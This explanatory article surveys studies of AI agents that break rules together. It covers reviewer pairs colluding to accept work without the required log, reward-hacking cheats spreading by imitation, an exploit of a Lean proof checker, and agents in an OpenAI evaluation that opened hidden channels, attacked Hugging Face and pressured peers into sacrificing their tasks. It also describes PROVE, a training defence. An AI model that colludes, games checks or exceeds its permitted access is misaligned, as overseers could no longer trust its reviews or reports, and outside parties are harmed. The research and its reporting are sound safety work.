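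Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and 93.6% of the ten-episode runs had at least one episode in which both agents accepted without the log. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują* that this happened in 66% of all episodes and became the normal pattern in 79% of runs. Luo and colleagues recalculated the rates for ten of the 50 task sequences, and these ranged by model from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at its own tasks, but its rate was 82%.

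The two agents never both accepted in the first episode. They typically began by rejecting, and the feedback marked those verdicts wrong. After each episode they wrote private notes, and by the fourth, one agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Qwen3.6 agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8% of verdicts after a note relaxing the rule, compared with 11.4% after other notes. The agents learned from feedback stored in their memory, while the model's weights stayed the same.

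The researchers call an episode collusive whenever both agents accept without the log, even if they never discussed it. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept in 90% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 agents usually both decided to accept without discussing it. An agreement was unnecessary because each agent earned more by accepting on its own.

### Changing or removing the bonus

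When the researchers rewarded acceptance itself, the collusion rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero, although agents that simply wanted points should have accepted more often. The newspaper's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as a way of judging the work accurately. The model may also have treated a reward for approving anything as suspicious. The reported result covers only one model, but it suggests that a bonus's apparent purpose can matter as well as its size.

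Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what starts collusion and what keeps it going, using the same type of game with shorter conversations. Fifteen pairs from each of three models played ten episodes without any reward, and none colluded. Other pairs played with the reward until both agents had accepted twice, and Cahyono then changed one condition at a time. The table shows how often both agents accepted over the next four or five episodes.

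| Change (%) | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, accepting without the log could earn at most 10 − 10 = 0 points for that verdict, so it could never earn more than rejecting. Most pairs continued anyway. The agents needed the stated reward to start the behaviour, but their memory of past episodes could sustain it. Removing a badly chosen bonus may therefore not fix the problem. These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes.

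Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy that had no memory of the game. When the reward was stopped, the fresh copy never accepted, even though its partner kept accepting in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Imitation alone was therefore not enough to spread the behaviour in this game. When the reward continued, many pairs returned to collusion, and in two of the three models they did so faster than pairs of two fresh agents.

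### Is an impossible rule a fair test?

The game's instructions tell agents to maximise their reward while following the rule, but a pair that follows the rule earns very little and repeatedly hears that its verdicts are wrong. Neither agent can do anything else, such as send the case to a human. Cahyono considers it reasonable for agents to start accepting a summary in these circumstances, but finds accepting one harder to justify once the reward has stopped.

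Still, the agents could always obey the rule by rejecting, and breaking it did harm. In Luo and colleagues' tests, 13% of the work was faulty and the reviewer accepted faulty work in 10.5% of all verdicts, so about four-fifths of the faulty work got past the reviewer.

The impossible condition is also only part of the explanation. When Luo and colleagues let the agents send complete logs, the untrained model still accepted without a complete log in 47.5% of its verdicts. This figure is partly due to a strict check that required an exact copy of the log, but a check that ignored formatting still gave 35%.

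Cahyono's results are more encouraging. After agents that had been colluding were told that complete logs could be sent, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. They could still check each other's work properly when they had the means. However, the test counted only missed faults, so it does not show how often they would have approved correct work without reading the log.

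The game is therefore a fair test of what agents do when a rule conflicts with a bonus, a conflict people also face at work. But the 93.6% figure is not a good estimate of how often agents would collude under a rule they could reasonably satisfy.

### Training agents to require evidence

PROVE is a training method intended to stop this behaviour. The obvious approach would be to reward correct verdicts and add a penalty for approving faulty work, but the penalty would have to be very large. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra λ (lambda). Without the log, an agent that accepts earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and one that rejects earns 1 − 2p. Rejecting is better only if

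λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty λ has to be larger when the agents are better at their tasks. It must be above about 11 at p = 0.87 and above 36 at p = 0.95.

Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by making the reward depend on whether the reviewer received the evidence. Software checks this by comparing the messages with the original log.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
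| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better, even with a good partner, but with the log an agent earns more by judging the work correctly than by refusing to check it. Each verdict gets its own reward, and each private note gets the reward of the verdict that follows it. A message gets the average reward for both agents' verdicts, because it affects what both can check. Training compares each step with the same step in other attempts, so a good verdict can earn credit even in an attempt that goes badly overall.

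The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode interactions. They changed only the reward used to update the model, so the agents still saw the original joint bonus. The table shows the results on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each.

| Result (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Individual verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5 | 5.5 |
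| Acceptances when the complete log had arrived | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Agent's own task correct | 87.0 | 86.5 |

The first two rows cover only the version in which the log was too long to send. The trained agents were told that a rejection was wrong more than three times as often as the untrained ones were, because they rejected more often. They still sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rule, but they accepted without the log after only 9% of those notes, compared with 72% before training. A trained agent also stayed reliable when paired with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The partner's behaviour hardly changed.

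The method also rewards agents for getting their own tasks right. Without this reward, agents that had completed a third of the training solved 80.8% of their tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method. They also colluded more often (25.0% against 8.3%). Training the model only to review apparently made it worse at doing the work it was supposed to review.

These are large improvements, but they come from one model in one game. They held when the rule was reworded and the message limits changed, which shows that the model had not just memorised the original wording. But when complete logs could be sent, 33% of the trained model's verdicts were still acceptances made without a complete log, by the strict check. The method also needs software outside the agents' control to check whether the evidence arrived, and it would not work for a rule that requires judgement about whether the evidence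 is good enough.

Luo and colleagues argue that training on the joint bonus would teach agents to collude. Their calculation supports this, but they do not report training a comparison model on that bonus. PROVE therefore shows that the right training reward can reduce joint rule-breaking, but it does not show that training on a group reward causes it.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Rule-breaking can also spread among agents that share no reward. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with design and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents, most of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to tailor a program to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could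 not complete the task. Unlike the agents in the collusion game, these agents had an approved way to respond to an impossible task.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid describes this cheating as spontaneous but traces it to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68, so being in a team was not the cause. The sentence was a stated incentive because it described how to succeed, even though it offered no points.

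Imitation had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The accepted cheat gave agents both a method that worked and a sign that the system tolerated it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the sign of tolerance mattered separately from the method.

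Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. It is hard to tell how much of this was imitation, because agents with an empty record had cheated in 6% of cases without the sentence about acceptance and in 44% with it, and the reviewer experiment has no listed comparison group that saw no cheat.

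Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record labelled the cheat as accepted.

The results varied between models and tasks. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when it contained none. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks were given a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

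All the models had fixed weights, so none of them learned this cheating through training during the experiments. The results show that cheating can spread without a group reward, but not whether a group reward would make it spread further.

### An exploit that other agents reported

Google DeepMind's study of 100 agents gives more mixed evidence. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They shared a library of accepted proofs and could message each other. Their instructions required genuine proofs and forbade trying to get round the checks.

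The agents had solved 37 problems when one of them found a weakness in the checking system that let it pass off trivial proofs as real ones. The trick spread through the library and private messages in about 27 minutes, and agents used it to "solve" the other 34 problems. About 9% of the agents exploited the weakness, and another 5% did so after first following the rules. About 24% reported it or warned others, and 62% never noticed it.

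Among the agents that knew about the exploit, those that objected therefore outnumbered those that used it by 24 to 14. This result is hard to compare with the very different 94% in Vaid's experiments, because Vaid used different models and placed the cheat in a file that agents could easily consult while working. The DeepMind figures also come from a single group of agents that influenced one another, so another run might turn out differently.

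The objectors could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody monitored their reports as they came in. Some objectors proposed sensible repairs to the checking system, but the proposals could not stop the exploit during the experiment.

Competition seems to have encouraged the cheating. The first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so honest agents lost problems to agents that cheated and finished faster. A team reward for every solved problem would have removed this race, but it would also have rewarded the objectors for each false proof that was accepted, which might have discouraged them from objecting. This worry is reasonable because reporting to humans declined during Avalon-M1's training, although the cause of that decline is unknown.

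### Agents that risked their own tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. METR calls these attempts "self-risking experiments".

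Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a general way to fool the scoring system. Some volunteered to shut down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. In several of these experiments, the volunteer's run crashed or ended, while the other agents kept what it had learned.

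Volunteering did not always require much generosity. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One recruiter told an agent that its score was already worthless because it had seen its answer by improper means, while the experiment could save hundreds of others. An agent that accepted this argument would have expected to lose almost nothing by helping. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts and warns that these readers may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

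Little is known about the rewards behind this behaviour, including whether training rewarded the agents as a group. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. But METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

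A sociologist at Tel Aviv University, Or Rubin, offers three hypotheses in i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026). Training models to be agreeable may make them give in to repeated requests, the models may reproduce examples of self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded a shared objective. The recruiters' persistence fits the first hypothesis, but without details of the training, it is unclear whether a shared reward played any part.
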